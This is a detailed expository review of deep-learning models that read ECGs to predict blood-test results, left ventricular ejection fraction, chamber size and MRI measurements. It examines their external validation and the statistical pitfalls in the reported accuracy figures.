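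The NT-proBNP result is the most convincing, because networks that use only the ECG also do well. The network from Kobe reached 0.84 on patients from the same Boston hospital without using vital signs or being trained there. The network that reached 0.903 may have done better because of its extra inputs, because it was trained on the hospital's own patients, or both. The main paper does not report results for the ECG alone or for the other inputs alone, so these explanations can't be separated.

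The paracetamol result shows why that matters. Paracetamol (acetaminophen) is a common painkiller that damages the liver in overdose, and it has no well-known effect on the ECG at these concentrations. Doctors measure it mainly when they suspect an overdose, so the network had to identify which of the tested patients had recently taken a substantial amount. Age, sex, heart rate and blood pressure could all help with that. The ECG might help too, because people often take several drugs in an overdose, and some, such as certain antidepressants, change the ECG.

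None of these clues requires the drug to affect the heart, so the network most likely recognised the circumstances of an overdose. The wide interval, from 0.750 to 0.931, suggests that few patients in the test set had a high level. The network's output might still help a hospital decide whom to test, but it would be dangerous for a doctor to treat it as a measurement when deciding whether a patient needs the antidote, because that decision depends on the concentration and the time since the overdose.

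Shibata and colleagues found something similar for potassium in Kobe. Adding the chest X-ray to the ECG improved the detection of potassium above 5.5 mmol/L (95% interval for the gain in AUROC, 0.04 to 0.20), but the combination did no better than the X-ray alone. An X-ray doesn't record electrical activity, so it must predict potassium from signs of the patient's condition, such as an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs or perhaps a dialysis catheter. Shibata and colleagues note that high potassium was rare in their data, so the figures are imprecise. But if a chest X-ray can predict high potassium, an ECG network can also predict it from signs of the patient's condition, even though potassium affects the heart's electrical activity directly.

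Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff also had the network forecast whether an abnormal result would appear within the next 30, 60 or 120 minutes. The AUROC for NT-proBNP was 0.90 to 0.92. The task counted any abnormal result in that period, and most patients whose NT-proBNP will be high in an hour already have a high level now, so the high AUROC does not mean that the network predicted a change. As a next step, the team proposes studying patients whose results go from normal to abnormal.

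Results are much weaker with a single lead and without the extra inputs. In *AnyECG-Lab*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 108 abnormalities using only lead II from bedside monitors in Stanford's emergency department. They describe an AUROC of 0.65 or above as strong, and 33 abnormalities reached that level. Only eight would meet the Boston study's stricter standard. NT-proBNP above 300 pg/mL was again near the top, at 0.78. The AUROC was 0.71 for potassium below 3.5 mmol/L, 0.68 for potassium above 5.0 mmol/L, and 0.71 for creatinine above 1.3 mg/dL. It was only 0.55 for raised troponin I, a marker of injury to heart muscle, although doctors routinely use the ECG to look for such injury.

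Even these figures may be too high. The team divided its data by hospital visit instead of by patient, so the network could have recognised some people in the test set from its training. The demographic table lists 31,805 people, with 26,687 in the training set and 8,140 in the test set, which implies that about 3,000 people, more than a third of the test set, were in both.

The confidence intervals are too narrow as well, because the team took up to 200 ten-second segments for each blood test and treated them as separate results. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.85 for low lactate dehydrogenase, is based on 1,486 abnormal segments, which could come from as few as eight blood tests. At the low end of the table, high blood iron has an AUROC of 0.41 with an interval of 0.40 to 0.42, entirely below the 0.5 expected from chance. It is more plausible that the network happened to misjudge a handful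 of patients, each counted many times, than that it is reliably worse than chance.

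## Studies of ejection fraction and other imaging measurements

Researchers can pair old ECGs with heart scans as they do with blood tests. This has the same drawback, since patients have a scan on file only if a doctor had a reason to order one. Most of this work concerns LVEF. Some models flag an LVEF below a cut-off, and others estimate the percentage.

### The 2019 Mayo Clinic model

Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a convolutional network on twelve-lead ECGs from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients who had also had an ultrasound. The network flagged an LVEF of 35% or below using the ECG alone. In 52,870 other patients, it had an AUROC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

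About 8% of the test patients had an LVEF that low, according to the Mayo Clinic (2019). At that prevalence, about 34% of flagged patients would have a low LVEF, as would between 1% and 2% of cleared patients. The network's overall accuracy was 85.7%. Clearing everyone would be 92% accurate but would find no cases, so accuracy is a poor way to judge a test for an uncommon condition.

The team wanted a screening test for people without symptoms. Attia and colleagues put the share of the general population who have a weak ventricle but no symptoms at 3% to 6%. If 3% of the people screened had an LVEF of 35% or below, and the test's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 16% of the people it flagged would have an LVEF that low.

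A larger study from Taiwan shows how much the choice of patients matters. Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiographic screening for left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, trained a network to flag an LVEF below 40% from the ECG alone. They tested it on 190,316 patients who had an ultrasound within two weeks of the ECG. The AUROC was 0.95, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 86%. Because only 4.3% of the patients had a low LVEF, just 22% of the 33,535 patients flagged by the network had one. A negative result was correct 99.5% of the time.

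In a separate group of 83,787 patients whose ultrasound came more than two weeks after the ECG, only 1.1% had an LVEF below 40%. If sensitivity and specificity were the same in that group, about 7% of flags would be correct. Nearly 1.2 million other patients had an ECG but no ultrasound. They were on average 13 years younger than the test patients. The team recorded six conditions, including diabetes and high blood pressure, and 74% of the patients without an ultrasound had none of them, compared with 31% of the test patients. A screening programme would mostly reach people like these, for whom the study has no LVEF measurements.

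### Ejection fraction in several classes

A single cut-off puts a patient with an LVEF of 42% in the same group as one with 65%. Karabayir, Gilbert and Valika (2026), in *ECG-based artificial intelligence for classifying left ventricular dysfunction and heart failure*, trained a model at Wake Forest to separate four classes: an LVEF below 40%, an LVEF from 40% to 49%, heart failure with a normal LVEF, and none of these. They used 1,078,198 ECGs from 165,243 patients and built two versions, one for all twelve leads and one for lead I alone. These are the results on patients from the same health system whom the team had kept out of training:

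| | Share of patients | AUROC, twelve leads | AUROC, lead I |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVEF below 40% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| LVEF 40% to 49% | 8% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Heart failure with LVEF 50% or above | 2% | 0.80 | 0.75 |

If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the condition, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 82% each. At an AUROC of 0.81, both fall to about 73%, so the model would miss more than a quarter of the patients in the middle range and falsely flag more than a quarter of everyone else.

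Adding clinical risk factors to the ECG did not significantly improve the results, perhaps because the network had already inferred some of that information from the ECG. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* (Karabayir and Akbilgic, 2025) reports that patients who had heart failure with a normal LVEF were 67 years old on average, compared with 57 for those in none of the three disease classes. If ages in both groups follow bell curves, ranking patients by age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.68, so part of the 0.80 for this class may come from signs of age. The class also requires a doctor's diagnosis of heart failure, so it isn't purely an imaging result.

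The model's results with lead I, the view that many smartwatches record, were close to those with the full ECG. However, the team took lead I from hospital ECGs and did not test the model on recordings from wearables, according to Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *AI tool detects hard-to-identify heart dysfunction from standard ECGs* (2026). A pilot in a family medicine clinic is under way.

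Single leads did much worse in West Virginia. Devkota, Prajapati and colleagues (2025), in *AI analysis for ejection fraction estimation from 12-lead ECG*, used records from 55,500 patients because earlier models had been trained mostly on urban populations. They compared methods ranging from random forests to transformers and tried several LVEF cut-offs. Despite the title, the main result is for classification, with an AUROC of around 0.86 from the best networks. Individual leads were not enough for accurate results, although certain combinations worked considerably better. The amount of training data may be one reason for the difference from Wake Forest. The results suggest that a larger dataset would improve accuracy, according to West Virginia University's *WVU researchers train AI to diagnose heart failure in rural patients* (2025).

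### Why the middle range is harder

A patient with an LVEF of 45% usually has milder heart damage than one with an LVEF of 25%, and milder damage tends to change the ECG less. In the Wake Forest data, 92% of the ECGs were in the class without dysfunction or heart failure, so detecting the middle range mostly means separating slightly weak hearts from healthy ones.

Other models show the same pattern at two cut-offs. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiogram Predicted Left Ventricle Diameter as an Independent Risk Factor*, estimated LVEF from the ECG alone in Taipei. The review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* gives results for a network called DeepECG-SSL. *A Screening Method for Determining Left Ventricular Systolic Function* describes a small study that combined measurements from a single ECG channel with the patient's sex.

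| | AUROC at the higher cut-off | AUROC at the lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.88 (50%) | 0.96 (35%) |
| DeepECG-SSL | 0.89 (below 50%) | 0.93 (40% or below) |
| Single-channel study | 0.85 (below 52% in men, 54% in women) | 0.97 (below 40%) |

The last figure is very uncertain because few patients in the small study had an LVEF below 40%. The AUROCs at the higher cut-offs probably overstate how well these models detect an LVEF between 40% and 49%, because a group with an LVEF below 50% also includes the severe cases, which are easier to detect.

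Errors in the ultrasound readings add to the problem, because the middle class is only ten points wide. If the readings have an error with a standard deviation of 5 points, a patient with a true LVEF of 45% would have a reading outside the 40% to 50% range about a third of the time. A patient with a true LVEF of 53% would have a reading below 50% about 27% of the time. Patients with an LVEF just above 50% are common, so many people with the middle-range label may have a true LVEF just inside the normal range, and even a perfect model would appear to make mistakes on them.

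Suppose a model's LVEF estimates have errors centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is close to what the studies below found. Suppose also that the model flags everyone whose estimate is below 40%.

| True LVEF | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 20% | 98% |
| 38% | 58% |
| 42% | 42% |
| 60% | 2% |

For patients with an LVEF of 38% or 42%, the flag is little better than chance. The model could still have a high sensitivity overall if most patients with low LVEF were far below the cut-off. A doctor therefore needs an ultrasound, not an ECG flag, to decide whether a patient near 35% qualifies for a defibrillator or whether someone near 50% has reduced ejection fraction under the new European definition.

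Some researchers are dividing ejection fraction into narrower classes. *A Multimodal and Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Diagnosing Multi-Class Ejection Fraction* (2026) uses four (below 30%, 30% to 40%, 40% to 50%, and 50% or above), and its model also uses health-record data. Narrower classes put more patients close to a boundary, so doctors would have to treat neighbouring classes as a range.

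### Ejection fraction as a number

Thambiraj, Bollepalli and Johnson made the largest of these attempts to estimate LVEF as a percentage, using 236,623 pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds from 191,941 patients. They trained one network on the ECG alone and a "hybrid" on the ECG plus structured features, then built a personalised version of each.

| Mean absolute error (LVEF points) | General model | Personalised model |
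|---|---|---|
| ECG alone | 7.71 | 5.98 |
| ECG and structured features | 7.84 | 6.75 |

The extra features didn't help in either version. The team also reports an AUROC of 0.88 for an LVEF of 40% or below, with a sensitivity of 92% and a negative predictive value of 98%.

The usefulness of the study's headline result, an error of 5.98, depends on what "personalised" means, which the abstract doesn't define. A common way to personalise a medical model is to adjust it with earlier measurements from the same patient. If Thambiraj and colleagues did this, the lower error applies only to people who have already had an ultrasound, and someone having a first ECG in a clinic without ultrasound would get the general model, with its error of 7.71. The dataset has 44,682 more pairs than patients, so at most 23% of the patients had more than one pair.

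A model that uses an earlier LVEF also needs to be compared with that earlier reading, to show that the ECG improves the estimate. Suppose again that ultrasound readings have an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a patient's heart had not changed, two readings would differ by 5.6 points on average. Repeating the last reading would therefore give a mean absolute error of 5.6 in such patients, slightly better than 5.98, without using the ECG. The comparison is especially important in patients whose LVEF has risen or fallen, because repeating the last reading would give larger errors in them and a new estimate would be most useful.

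Chen and colleagues in Taipei found a mean absolute error of 7.95 points, similar to the general model's. They trained their network on 99,692 ECGs, each with an ultrasound within seven days, and tested it on 7,551 other patients from the same hospital. The differences from ultrasound had a mean of 1.2 points and a standard deviation of 10.5, so the limits of agreement were about 21 points either side of the mean.

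LVEF in these patients averaged 65.3%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, so guessing the average for everyone would give a root mean squared error of 11.4 points. The network's error was 10.6 points, only 7% lower, even though the correlation between estimated and measured LVEF was 0.59.

The training method probably explains why a moderate correlation produced so little improvement. Very low LVEF values are rare, so Chen and colleagues showed the network these cases more often than they occurred. This helps the network recognize weak hearts, but it also spreads the estimates further from the mean, which increases squared error. The published figures suggest that the estimates had a standard deviation of nearly 12 points, about the same as the measured values. With a correlation of 0.59, squared error is smallest when the estimates have a standard deviation of about 6.7. Rescaling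 them to match would have reduced the root mean squared error to about 9.2 points without changing the AUROC.

Chen and colleagues obtained some LVEF values by tracing the ventricle on ultrasound, some by measuring along a single line through it, and some by visual estimate. These differences in method contribute to the disagreement between the network and ultrasound, but they are unlikely to account for most of it. If the ultrasound errors had a standard deviation of 5 points and were independent of the network's errors, the network's errors would still have a standard deviation of 9.3 points.

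The acceptable size of an error depends on the decision. *EchoRisk* (2026), a benchmark for software that analyses heart ultrasound, treats an LVEF error of up to 5 points as clinically acceptable and notes that errors above 10 points may change treatment near important cut-offs. The table below applies those limits to the ECG models and to two networks that use ultrasound images, the first reported in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* and the second in *The segmentation ceiling* (2026). The percentages assume that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

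| | Mean absolute error (points) | Within 5 points | Wrong by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, Chen and colleagues | 7.95 | 38% | 32% |
| ECG, general model, Thambiraj and colleagues | 7.71 | 40% | 30% |
| ECG, personalised model, Thambiraj and colleagues | 5.98 | 50% | 18% |
| Ultrasound, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* | 5.6 | 52% | 15% |
| Ultrasound, *The segmentation ceiling* | 4.08 | 67% | 5% |

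The general ECG models would be wrong by more than 10 points in about three in ten patients. The personalised model comes close to the weaker ultrasound result, but the two results come from different patients, and part of the model's accuracy may come from an earlier ultrasound.

Even the better ultrasound network's estimates shrank slightly toward the mean. Its limits of agreement were −10.2 to +10.9 points, about half as wide as those of the Taipei ECG model.

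### Chamber size

Chen and colleagues also estimated the left ventricle's diameter in millimetres, both when full and after contraction. They counted a full ventricle wider than 56 mm as enlarged and one wider than 65 mm as severely enlarged.

| | Ultrasound mean ± standard deviation | Mean absolute error | Standard deviation of the differences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter when full (mm) | 47.3 ± 7.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0.53 |
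| Diameter after contraction (mm) | 29.8 ± 6.7 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 0.59 |

The errors were almost as large as the differences between patients. At a second hospital, the estimates of both diameters were no better than guessing the average. For the diameter of the full ventricle, the limits of agreement were about 13 mm either side of the ultrasound value, while the range for mild enlargement is only 9 mm wide. A patient with an estimate of 56 mm could therefore have a normal ventricle or a severely enlarged one. The study doesn't report how much repeated ultrasound measurements of the same ventricle differ, so it's unclear how much of the error comes from the ultrasound measurements themselves.

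The results looked much better when the team used the same estimates to flag enlarged ventricles. The AUROC was 0.83 for mild enlargement and 0.93 for severe enlargement. A negative result for severe enlargement was correct 99.7% of the time, mainly because the condition was rare, but only 9.5% of the flags for it were correct. The output could help a doctor choose whom to send for an ultrasound, but not track whether a ventricle is growing.

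Other models only flag an abnormality rather than estimate a measurement. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for detecting cardiac enlargement using electrocardiograms* (Cheng, 2026) describes a network by Zhu and colleagues that detects enlarged atria and thickened or enlarged ventricles. The network had higher average sensitivity than people reading the ECGs, and versions that used only four leads still performed well. Higher sensitivity alone is weak evidence that the network is better, because a model can raise its sensitivity by flagging more people.

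The network in *An ECG foundation model for generalizable cardiac function prediction across the lifespan* flags weak and enlarged ventricles in children and adults. The researchers first trained it on 782,138 ECGs, mostly from children, and then adjusted it for each task using ECGs paired with heart scans. With only 100 pairs, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 for low LVEF at a cut-off of 40%, while the other networks tested stayed below 0.65. This initial training is useful for rare heart conditions, where few patients have had both an ECG and a scan.

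### Wall thickness, muscle mass and other MRI measurements

The UK Biobank has both MRI scans and ECGs from tens of thousands of volunteers, and several groups have used these pairs to train networks that need only the ECG once trained.

Alvarez-Florez, Bujalance-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for CMR-Guided ECG Representations*, did this in three stages with 34,142 pairs of ECGs and MRI scans, each pair taken on the same day. In the first stage, one network learned to fill in hidden parts of ECGs. Two others learned to estimate heart measurements from MRI scans, one using images taken when the heart was full of blood and the other using images taken when it was contracted. Each network summarises a recording or scan as a list of numbers.

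In the second stage, the team adjusted the ECG network so that its summary of a person's ECG resembled the summaries of that person's own scans more than those of other people's scans. This method is called contrastive learning. For each ECG, training minimises:

Loss = −log [exp(similarity to own scan ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(similarity to each scan ÷ τ)]

The sum covers all the scans in the current batch, including the person's own. The loss is near zero when the ECG matches that person's scan much better than any other. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss penalises other scans that match almost as well. In the third stage, a separate small network for each measurement converted the ECG summary into an estimate.

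The method outputs a measurement, and the team tested it on volunteers left out of training. The table compares the full method with the same ECG network before it learned from the scans. The last column, calculated from R², shows how much smaller the root mean squared error is than it would be if the average were predicted for everyone.

| | R², without MRI training | R², with MRI training | Reduction in error |
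|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular volume when full | 0.61 | 0.65 | 41% |
| Left ventricular muscle mass | 0.64 | 0.68 | 44% |
| Average wall thickness | 0.63 | 0.67 | 43% |
| LVEF | 0.48 | 0.57 | 35% |
| Lengthwise shortening (strain) | 0.46 | 0.57 | 34% |

Learning from MRI helped most with measurements of how the heart moves. For volume, a simpler version that learned from a single MRI slice did slightly better than the full method, with an R² of 0.67.

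These are strong results for an ECG, but some of the accuracy may come from the volunteers' sex. Men's hearts are larger on average, and the team's ECG networks could distinguish men from women with an AUROC of up to 0.87. In an invented example, heart muscle mass averages 100 g in men and 70 g in women, with a standard deviation of 15 g within each sex. If the group had equal numbers of men and women, a program given only each person's sex would have an R² of 0.50. Alvarez-Florez and colleagues compared their ECG networks with one another, but not with a model based on age, sex, height and weight. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the ECG adds to estimates of volume, mass or wall thickness.

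Sex is less likely to explain the LVEF result, because LVEF differs much less between men and women. But the R² of 0.57 is more than twice the 0.26 implied by the correlation in *CARDIAC-FM*, which also compared ECG estimates with LVEF from MRI. Learning from scans can't explain most of this gap, because the network reached 0.48 without it. It would be sensible to wait for another team to reproduce the higher figure before relying on it.

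The team doesn't report errors in millilitres or grams, or results from repeated scans of the same people, so the estimates can't be compared directly with the variability of MRI itself. For a rough comparison, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* reports that networks measuring ventricular volumes from ultrasound images had a correlation of 0.95 with experts' measurements, which leaves about 10% of the variation unexplained. The ECG estimates of volume leave about 35% unexplained.

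For thickened heart muscle, some researchers use MRI only to decide who has the condition, then train a model to flag it. *Deep learning to predict left ventricular hypertrophy from the electrocardiogram* cites an earlier model of this kind, which used clinical variables as well as the ECG. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 in 37,534 UK Biobank participants but had limited specificity. The network in *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) was also trained on paired MRI scans, but it flags heart muscle disease and its type and does not report wall thickness or volume.

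Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Electrocardiograms to Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging Useful for Cardiac Assessment*, estimated 82 heart measurements using 42,483 pairs of ECGs and MRI scans. According to their summary, learning from MRI improved R² by 24.8% over a network trained from scratch. It is hard to judge accuracy from this relative gain, because an increase in R² from 0.20 to 0.25 and one from 0.60 to 0.75 are both 25%.

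Ding and colleagues also compared their network with doctors on 111 patients from a hospital in Hangzhou, 77 of whom had heart muscle disease. Using only the ECG, the network was 13.9% more accurate at detecting the disease than the average doctor who had both the ECG and a real MRI scan. The group was small, and calling every patient ill would have been correct 69% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show how the network would compare in an ordinary clinic, where the disease is much rarer.

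The same system can turn an ECG into a moving picture that looks like an MRI scan, which the team presents as a way to make the results easier to interpret. The network creates each picture from the ECG and from what hearts looked like in its training data, so a thick heart wall in the picture is as uncertain as a numerical estimate would be. A doctor could easily mistake the picture for a real scan.

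## Tests in other hospitals, countries and populations

Most of the teams described above tested their LVEF models on patients from the same hospital or health system that supplied the training data. These held-out tests don't measure how well a model works with different ECG machines, a different patient population or a different ultrasound department.

External validation means running the finished model, unchanged, on patients from another hospital, country or population. ECG machines filter recordings before saving them, and the model may rely on a detail that another manufacturer's filter removes. The new patients may be younger or less ill, and low LVEF may be rarer among them. The reference measurement can also differ, since one department traces the ventricle in two views while another estimates LVEF by eye. When a model does worse on the new patients, it is often hard to tell which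 difference is responsible.

An experiment at four hospitals shows how much a held-out test set can hide. Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022), in *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, trained the same network design four times to detect an LVEF below 40% from the ECG alone, each time with recordings from a different hospital. They then tested every version at all four. These are the AUROCs for two of them:

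| Training hospital | Own test patients | Other three hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's, Boston | 0.913 | 0.905 to 0.915 |
| Keio, Tokyo | 0.914 | 0.849 to 0.877 |

The two models performed equally well when each was tested on its own test patients. At Massachusetts General Hospital, with both models' cut-offs set to give a sensitivity of 80%, 41% of the Boston model's positive results were correct, compared with 27% of the Tokyo model's. The Boston model also matched the Tokyo model on the Tokyo patients, with an AUROC of 0.915.

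The Tokyo model may have depended more on local details because its training set was smaller, with 30,836 ECGs from Keio compared with 75,033 from Brigham and Women's. Yagi and colleagues also suspected differences in how manufacturers reduce noise, but they couldn't test this because no hospital had machines from several manufacturers.

### A complete device at four American sites

*Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial device that the company Anumana developed from the 2019 Mayo Clinic model. The device uses the ECG alone. It checks the quality of the recording, filters out noise and then reports only whether LVEF is likely to be 40% or below.

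Hospitals in Boston, New York, South Dakota and Utah each supplied records from 4,000 adults who had had an ECG and an ultrasound within 30 days of each other, with a median gap of one day. The team accepted only ultrasound LVEF measurements made by tracing the ventricle in two views, not visual estimates. Before the test, it fixed the device's cut-off and set a target of more than 80% for the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals for both sensitivity and specificity.

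The device met the target. Among the 13,960 patients whose ECGs it could read, 7.9% had a low LVEF. Sensitivity was 84.5% (95% interval 82.2% to 86.6%), specificity was 83.6% (82.9% to 84.2%) and the AUROC was 0.92. A positive result was correct 30.5% of the time and a negative result 98.4% of the time. These figures are close to those of the original model at the Mayo Clinic, although that model used an LVEF cut-off of 35%. Performance did not differ significantly between the four sites or between racial groups.

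The paper's counts also show how the device performs at different LVEF levels. The two middle rows below come from subtracting the published groups from the totals, so their percentages are approximate.

| LVEF on ultrasound | Patients | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or below | 545 | 92% |
| Above 30%, up to 40% | 551 | 77% |
| Above 40%, below 50% | 924 | 51% |
| 50% or above | 11,940 | 14% |

About a fifth of the false alarms came from patients in the third row of the table, whose hearts are weak by the new European definition. If the device is instead judged on detecting an LVEF below 50%, the share of its flags that are correct rises from 30.5% to about 46%, but sensitivity falls from 84.5% to about 69%. A European hospital using the device would therefore find more of its flags useful than the original figures indicate, but a negative result would be less reassuring.

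The device rejected 2,040 of the 16,000 ECGs. It rejected 1,719 of them because of the ECG machine's low-pass filter, a setting that smooths out the fastest changes in voltage. Judging by the site totals, it rejected less than 1% of the recordings from Boston and about 32% of those from Montefiore Medical Center in New York. A hospital can change the setting for future recordings but can't restore detail that the filter removed from old ones.

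Carter and colleagues also calculated a worst case that counts every rejected ECG as a wrong answer, which lowers sensitivity to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. This is deliberately harsh, since an error message doesn't mislead a doctor the way a wrong result does. But a patient whose ECG the device can't read doesn't benefit from it, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the device needs to know how many of its own recordings would fail. The study also excluded ECGs in which a pacemaker was driving the heartbeat, because the original training data had none.

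The study tested the model on new patients, but the researchers already had connections to it. Anumana funded the study, four authors work for the company, and several others co-invented the algorithm or related ones. Mayo Clinic, which may profit from sales, did the analysis without the company's involvement. Fixing the cut-off and the target beforehand left less room for choices that would favour the model.

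### Do cut-offs transfer?

The original Mayo model did much worse in Russia, where its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, ran it on 4,277 people aged 35 to 69 from a random sample of residents in Arkhangelsk and Novosibirsk. Only 26 of them (0.6%) had an LVEF of 35% or below, compared with 7.8% of the Mayo test patients.

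With its original cut-off, a score of 0.256 out of 1, the model found only 7 of the 26 cases, although its specificity was 97.4%. The team then tried lower cut-offs:

| Cut-off | People flagged | Cases found | Flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.256 | 118 | 7 of 26 | 5.9% |
| 0.0239 | 1,131 | 19 of 26 | 1.7% |
| 0.0163 | 1,543 | 22 of 26 | 1.4% |
| 0.0127 | 1,866 | 24 of 26 | 1.3% |

The original cut-off may have missed so many cases because they were milder and therefore harder to detect. The Mayo patients had seen a doctor who thought an ultrasound worthwhile, whereas the Russian researchers invited people regardless of their health. The healthy people in the Russian study were probably healthier too, which would explain the high specificity. Low prevalence is a less likely explanation for the missed cases and can't be the only one, because the network scores each ECG separately, regardless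 of how many other people are sick.

Errors in the ultrasound readings could also have contributed. The Russian study calculated LVEF in two ways, and the results agreed poorly, with an R² of 0.3. Attia and colleagues used the more reliable two-view method, but a few misreadings matter when a condition is this rare. If ultrasound wrongly gave 2 in 1,000 healthy people an LVEF of 35% or below, they would make up eight or nine of the 26 cases, and the model's negative results for them would be correct. The ECG machines also came from another manufacturer, so the recordings needed extra processing.

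Attia and colleagues concluded that different populations may need different cut-offs. Changing the cut-off would restore sensitivity but cause many more false alarms. The new cut-offs are also uncertain. The team chose them using the same 26 cases on which it then measured sensitivity, and the 95% interval for the cut-off of 0.0163 runs from 0.013 to 0.040.

*Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* (König, Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a test at a hospital in Leipzig of the model that Yagi and colleagues had put online. The test used 42,291 pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds from 31,944 patients. LVEF was below 40% in 14.9% of the pairs, and the AUROC was 0.88. The model came without a cut-off, so the hospital had to choose its own.

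The cut-off that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity was 0.047. At that cut-off, sensitivity was 82% and specificity 77%, and 40% of positive results and 96% of negative results were correct. To avoid overstating the model's performance, the team repeatedly drew random samples of the data, chose a cut-off in each, and measured performance on the records left out. A score of 0.05 was enough to count as positive in Leipzig, although a doctor who read it as an ordinary probability would probably ignore it.

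The Leipzig AUROC was 0.89 for an LVEF below 35% and 0.84 for one below 50%, so the European redefinition would make this model's task harder as well. The AUROC was also lower in patients aged 80 or over and in ECGs with a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex.

Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings of a later fall in LVEF. König and colleagues looked at patients with an LVEF of 50% or above who had another ultrasound at least three months later. Those with a score of 0.033 or more were about four times as likely as the rest to have an LVEF below 40% on the later scan, but only 9% of them did. Only 15% of all the patients had follow-up scans, presumably because their doctors had some reason to look again.

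Choosing a cut-off locally requires ultrasound results from many local patients with weak hearts. Leipzig had thousands of these results. Clinics without ultrasound have the most to gain from an ECG test, but they have no such results, so they need a cut-off that works without adjustment.

### A preset cut-off in Kenya

In Kenya, Ambarish Pandey of UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas and his colleagues tested a model from the Korean company Medical AI that looks for an LVEF below 40%. They recorded ECGs from almost 6,000 adults seeking routine care at eight health facilities, and 1,444 of these adults also had an ultrasound. The model's cut-off of 0.097 was set beforehand (European Society of Cardiology, 2025).

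In that group, 14.1% had a low LVEF. Sensitivity was 95.6%, specificity was 79.4%, and 99.1% of negative results were correct. These figures imply that about 43% of positive results were correct. The cut-off did not need lowering in this group, so the Russian result doesn't mean that every new population needs its own cut-off.

The model flagged 18.3% of the 5,992 people with usable ECGs, but more than half of its flags in the ultrasound group were false. The society's announcement describes everyone flagged, nearly one in five participants, as having the condition. UT Southwestern's *AI-powered electrocardiogram detects early signs of heart failure* (2026) makes the opposite mistake, attributing the 14.1% detected by ultrasound to the algorithm.

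The people who had an ultrasound were not typical of everyone screened. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that the model flagged about 31% of them, compared with 18.3% of everyone screened. The specificity of 79.4% can't hold for everyone screened, because the model would then have flagged 20.6% of people even if every heart were normal, which is more than the 18.3% it did flag.

This matters for sensitivity too. If flagged people are more likely to get a scan, the study finds most of the cases that the model caught and fewer of those it missed. A standard correction assumes that flagged people without a scan resemble flagged people with one, and likewise for those the model cleared:

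| | Ultrasound group | Everyone screened, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| LVEF below 40% | 14.1% | about 9% |
| Sensitivity | 95.6% | about 92% |
| Specificity | 79.4% | about 89% |

The corrected figures are still good, and arguably better for screening because there are fewer false alarms. But they depend on an assumption that may be wrong, since the people chosen for a scan may have been sicker in ways the ECG result doesn't capture. The drug company AstraZeneca funded the study, and Medical AI supplied the algorithm. Pandey has received consulting fees or honoraria from both.

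### Four models on the same patients

The AUROCs from Leipzig, Russia and the United States can't show which model is best, because each team tested different patients. Croon, Boonstra and colleagues ran several models on the same 1,203 patients in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram Models for Detection of Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (2026). According to the preprint, *AI-ECG for LVSD detection*, these patients had both an ECG and a heart MRI in routine care at Amsterdam UMC. The reference LVEF therefore came from MRI, although developers usually train such models on ultrasound measurements.

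The four models' AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without low LVEF, the weakest model could reach a sensitivity and specificity of about 75% each, and the strongest about 85%. Developers had reported AUROCs above 0.80 for all the models in the literature, so a published AUROC is a poor guide to how a model will compare with others. All four models did slightly worse on ECGs with a wide QRS complex or atrial fibrillation, much as in Leipzig.

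Croon and colleagues repeated the test on less complex patients, chosen so that 15% had a low LVEF, and the AUROCs rose to between 0.87 and 0.96. The models, hospital and MRI reference were unchanged, so the gain came entirely from the choice of patients. It is about as large as the difference between many competing models in the literature.

To find models to compare, the team had searched the literature and identified 51 models in 35 studies. It asked for access to them, and four research groups, from Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, shared theirs. Only 4 of the 51 models were therefore available for independent testing (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*).

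The only results for the other 47 come from their developers, and Croon and colleagues rated the risk of bias in the literature as high. The four may be better than average, because a team has more reason to share a model it expects to do well in another hospital. Their range of 0.83 to 0.93 may therefore not be typical of all 51.

Researchers may have reasons other than weak results for not sharing a model. Some models are commercial products. Yagi and colleagues withheld their network's settings because these might contain patients' personal information, and instead offered a website where anyone could submit an ECG and get a score. The Leipzig test shows that such a website can be enough for an independent check, although the process was slow. Each ECG took about 25 seconds, so submitting 42,291 of them one at a time would take about 12 days.

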